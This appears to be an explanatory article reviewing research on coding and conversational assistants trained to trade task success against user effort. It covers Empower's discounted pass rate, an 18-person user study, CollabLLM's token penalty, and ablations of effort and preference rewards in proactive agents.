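The simulated programmer accepted short suggestions from the untrained assistant almost as often as suggestions from Empower, but solved far fewer problems with the untrained assistant. Acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the finished program.

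Gemma had also written the training solutions, so the trained assistants had already seen the style of the programmer they were helping. That alone doesn't explain Empower's advantage, because the assistants trained on fixed lengths had seen the same solutions and did about as badly as the untrained ones. Empower also had the highest solution rate with a different simulated programmer, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, though its smallest lead there, 21.8% to 19.8% with standard errors of 1.9 points, could easily be chance.

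The abstract of the 2025 version reports an average improvement of 192% over assistants trained on fixed or random lengths. The detailed results show improvements from about 31% to 191%, depending on the assistant, the simulated programmer and the comparison. Ellis and colleagues' 2026 ICML abstract omits the 192% figure. The tests also did not include a simulated programmer working alone, so they do not show how much Empower helped or how much the other assistants got in the way.

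### What the discounted pass rate counts

The discounted pass rate is Ellis and colleagues' attempt to measure effort and success together. A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores:

γ^(α × tokens read + β × tokens written)

γ is set to 0.999, α to 0.1 and β to 0.5. If the programmer reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 tokens, reading and writing each add 100 to the exponent, and the score is 0.999^200, or about 0.82. The overall rate is the average score over all the problems.

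Effort reduces the score only when the program is correct, so an assistant gains nothing by saving the user work on a program that fails. A weighted sum of success and saved effort could reward the assistant for saving work even when the program fails.

The constants α and β are themselves weights, which set the effort of writing one token equal to that of reading five. A suggestion of any length is therefore worth reading only if the programmer would accept it at least 20% of the time. Ellis and colleagues chose the values to reflect that writing code is often harder than checking it, and to keep long correct programs from scoring close to zero. They did not measure the effort of either task with real programmers.

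The choice matters little for the comparison in the table, where every assistant's discounted pass rate is between 80% and 90% of its undiscounted rate. With the Llama programmer, correct programs took more effort with Empower than with the untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens, and kept about 74% of their value after discounting, compared with 81%. Empower still had the higher discounted rate because 28.2% of the programs written with it were correct, compared with 15.6% for the other assistant.

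### Eighteen programmers

In a pilot by Ellis and colleagues, participants tended to prefer the version of Empower with η = 4 and, among the comparison assistants, an untrained one limited to 20 tokens. In the main study, 18 people tried both assistants, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which.

Each participant wrote Python code to simulate either a walk across a grid with lava or typing on an unusual keyboard. They worked on the problem for 25 minutes without help, then started again with each assistant for 15 minutes. By the time they saw a suggestion, they had already thought about the solution and may have had a definite plan. This could favour an assistant that completes only the obvious parts.

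| Measure | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

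The preference for Empower had a p-value of 0.015, which matches a one-sided test in which 14 of 18 people preferred it. A two-sided test gives about 0.03. The difference in relevance was not significant. The difference in acceptance had a p-value of 0.0002, but that is close to the value obtained by treating thousands of suggestions as independent, even though they came from only 18 people.

Although Empower had a higher acceptance rate, each person accepted only about 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 from the other assistant. If accepted suggestions were of average length, Empower contributed about 730 characters per person and the other assistant about 1,690. Empower also showed people only about a third as much text. Participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less and left less to check.

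This makes it hard to tell whether stopping at decision points mattered in itself. A better comparison would be an assistant whose suggestions were equally few and short but stopped at random points. Ellis and colleagues also do not report whether people solved the problem more often or faster with one assistant than with the other.

Under the discounted pass rate, suggestions save as much effort as they take to read when people accept 20% of them. Both assistants' acceptance rates were well below that. Either both assistants took more effort than they saved, or people dismissed most suggestions without reading them in full. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that the metric overestimates the effort an unwanted suggestion takes.

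### Why the two thresholds differ

The threshold in the human study was 12.5 times the one in the simulation. Ellis and colleagues report results for only one value of η in each setting, so their results don't show how sensitive the method is to this choice. But the simulation differs from real programming in ways that could favour a low threshold.

The simulated programmer is told that it cannot change code it has already written, so accepting a single bad suggestion may ruin the program. People could delete code they had accepted, and they did. A wrong guess wastes a few seconds of their time, so they can benefit from bolder suggestions.

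The simulated programmer also wrote out its thoughts on every suggestion before deciding, and was instructed not to reject a suggestion for being short. A person may find a suggestion that only closes a bracket more distracting than useful. A designer who tuned η on this simulator could therefore end up with an assistant whose suggestions are too short for people.

Text by other models is often easier for a language model to predict than text by people. On programs that people wrote, η = 0.32 might therefore select shorter continuations than it did on the model-written training text.

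### Weighing task success against the user's effort

Other assistants learn from a weighted sum of the familiar kind. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to hold conversations about documents, code and mathematics. Their reward for a conversation is:

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The tokens are those the user has to read and write. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The assistant leaves decisions to the user by asking about them. When a simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words, the untrained model converted everything to lower case and dropped common words without asking. The trained model first asked which method the user wanted and how to handle errors.

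Wu and colleagues set the weight λ on the token penalty to 0.0005 for code and mathematics but only 0.0001 for documents, whose length varies more. They use the lower weight because the penalty is capped at 1, so too high a weight can remove the incentive to be brief. At 0.0001, a document conversation of 2,500 tokens has a penalty of 0.25. At 0.0005, the penalty would be 1.25, which the cap reduces to 1. Cutting the conversation to 2,100 tokens would still leave the penalty at 1, so the assistant would gain nothing from the cut.

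In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Users also spent 15.6% less time with it than with a model that was only instructed to be proactive, which often asked unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues compared several kinds of reward but did not vary λ, so their results do not show how much of the time saved was due to the penalty.

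Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalize questions more when they demand more effort from the user. Their agent receives a vague request and can question a simulated user who knows the precise version. The agent gets a bonus of 0.05 if it asks only questions that can be answered from the precise request. It loses 0.1 for each question the user cannot answer and 0.5 for each question that would require extra work, such as searching through code. A similar term rewards following the user's preferences, which can include not being asked any questions.

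If complete success earns 1 point, a question with a 0.5-point penalty is worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by at least that much. The training formula also limits each total reward to between 0 and 1, so penalties for burdensome questions have no effect when the agent fails completely, nor do bonuses when it succeeds completely.

Sun and colleagues tested the terms by removing them. These are the scores, out of 100, for finding the parts of a program that need changing:

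| Training reward | Task | Low user effort | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Adding both user terms lowered the task score by only half a point. The two user terms interfered more with each other, since each score was higher when the other term was absent. Training on the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences than before training. The effort score counts a wrong answer to a vague request as high effort if the agent asked nothing, so an agent cannot score well simply by not asking questions. But the comparison covers only the presence or absence of each term, and larger penalties might have lowered the task score more.

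*Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) reports a worse trade-off with a simpler penalty on the number of actions that involve the user. The penalty reduced the user's effort but could also harm task performance because the agent explored less. Tuning the weights alone did not improve the trade-off. One possible reason is that a flat penalty is the same for a question that keeps the task from failing as for one that wastes the user's time, whereas the penalties of Sun and colleagues depend on the effort involved.

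A small weight can have a large effect. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), a model learned to play Twenty Questions with a penalty of 0.05 per turn. The researchers added the penalty mainly for efficiency, but it affected success more than any other signal meant to stabilise training. Over 20 turns it adds up to 1 point, half the end-of-game reward of 2.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure and Credit Assignment* (2025) compares several weights on a term for the number of searches an agent makes. With a weight of 0, the number of turns was erratic and training was unstable. A weight of 0.1 gave the highest and steadiest accuracy. Tripling it to 0.3 made accuracy worse, even though the agent had no user whose patience or control it could affect.
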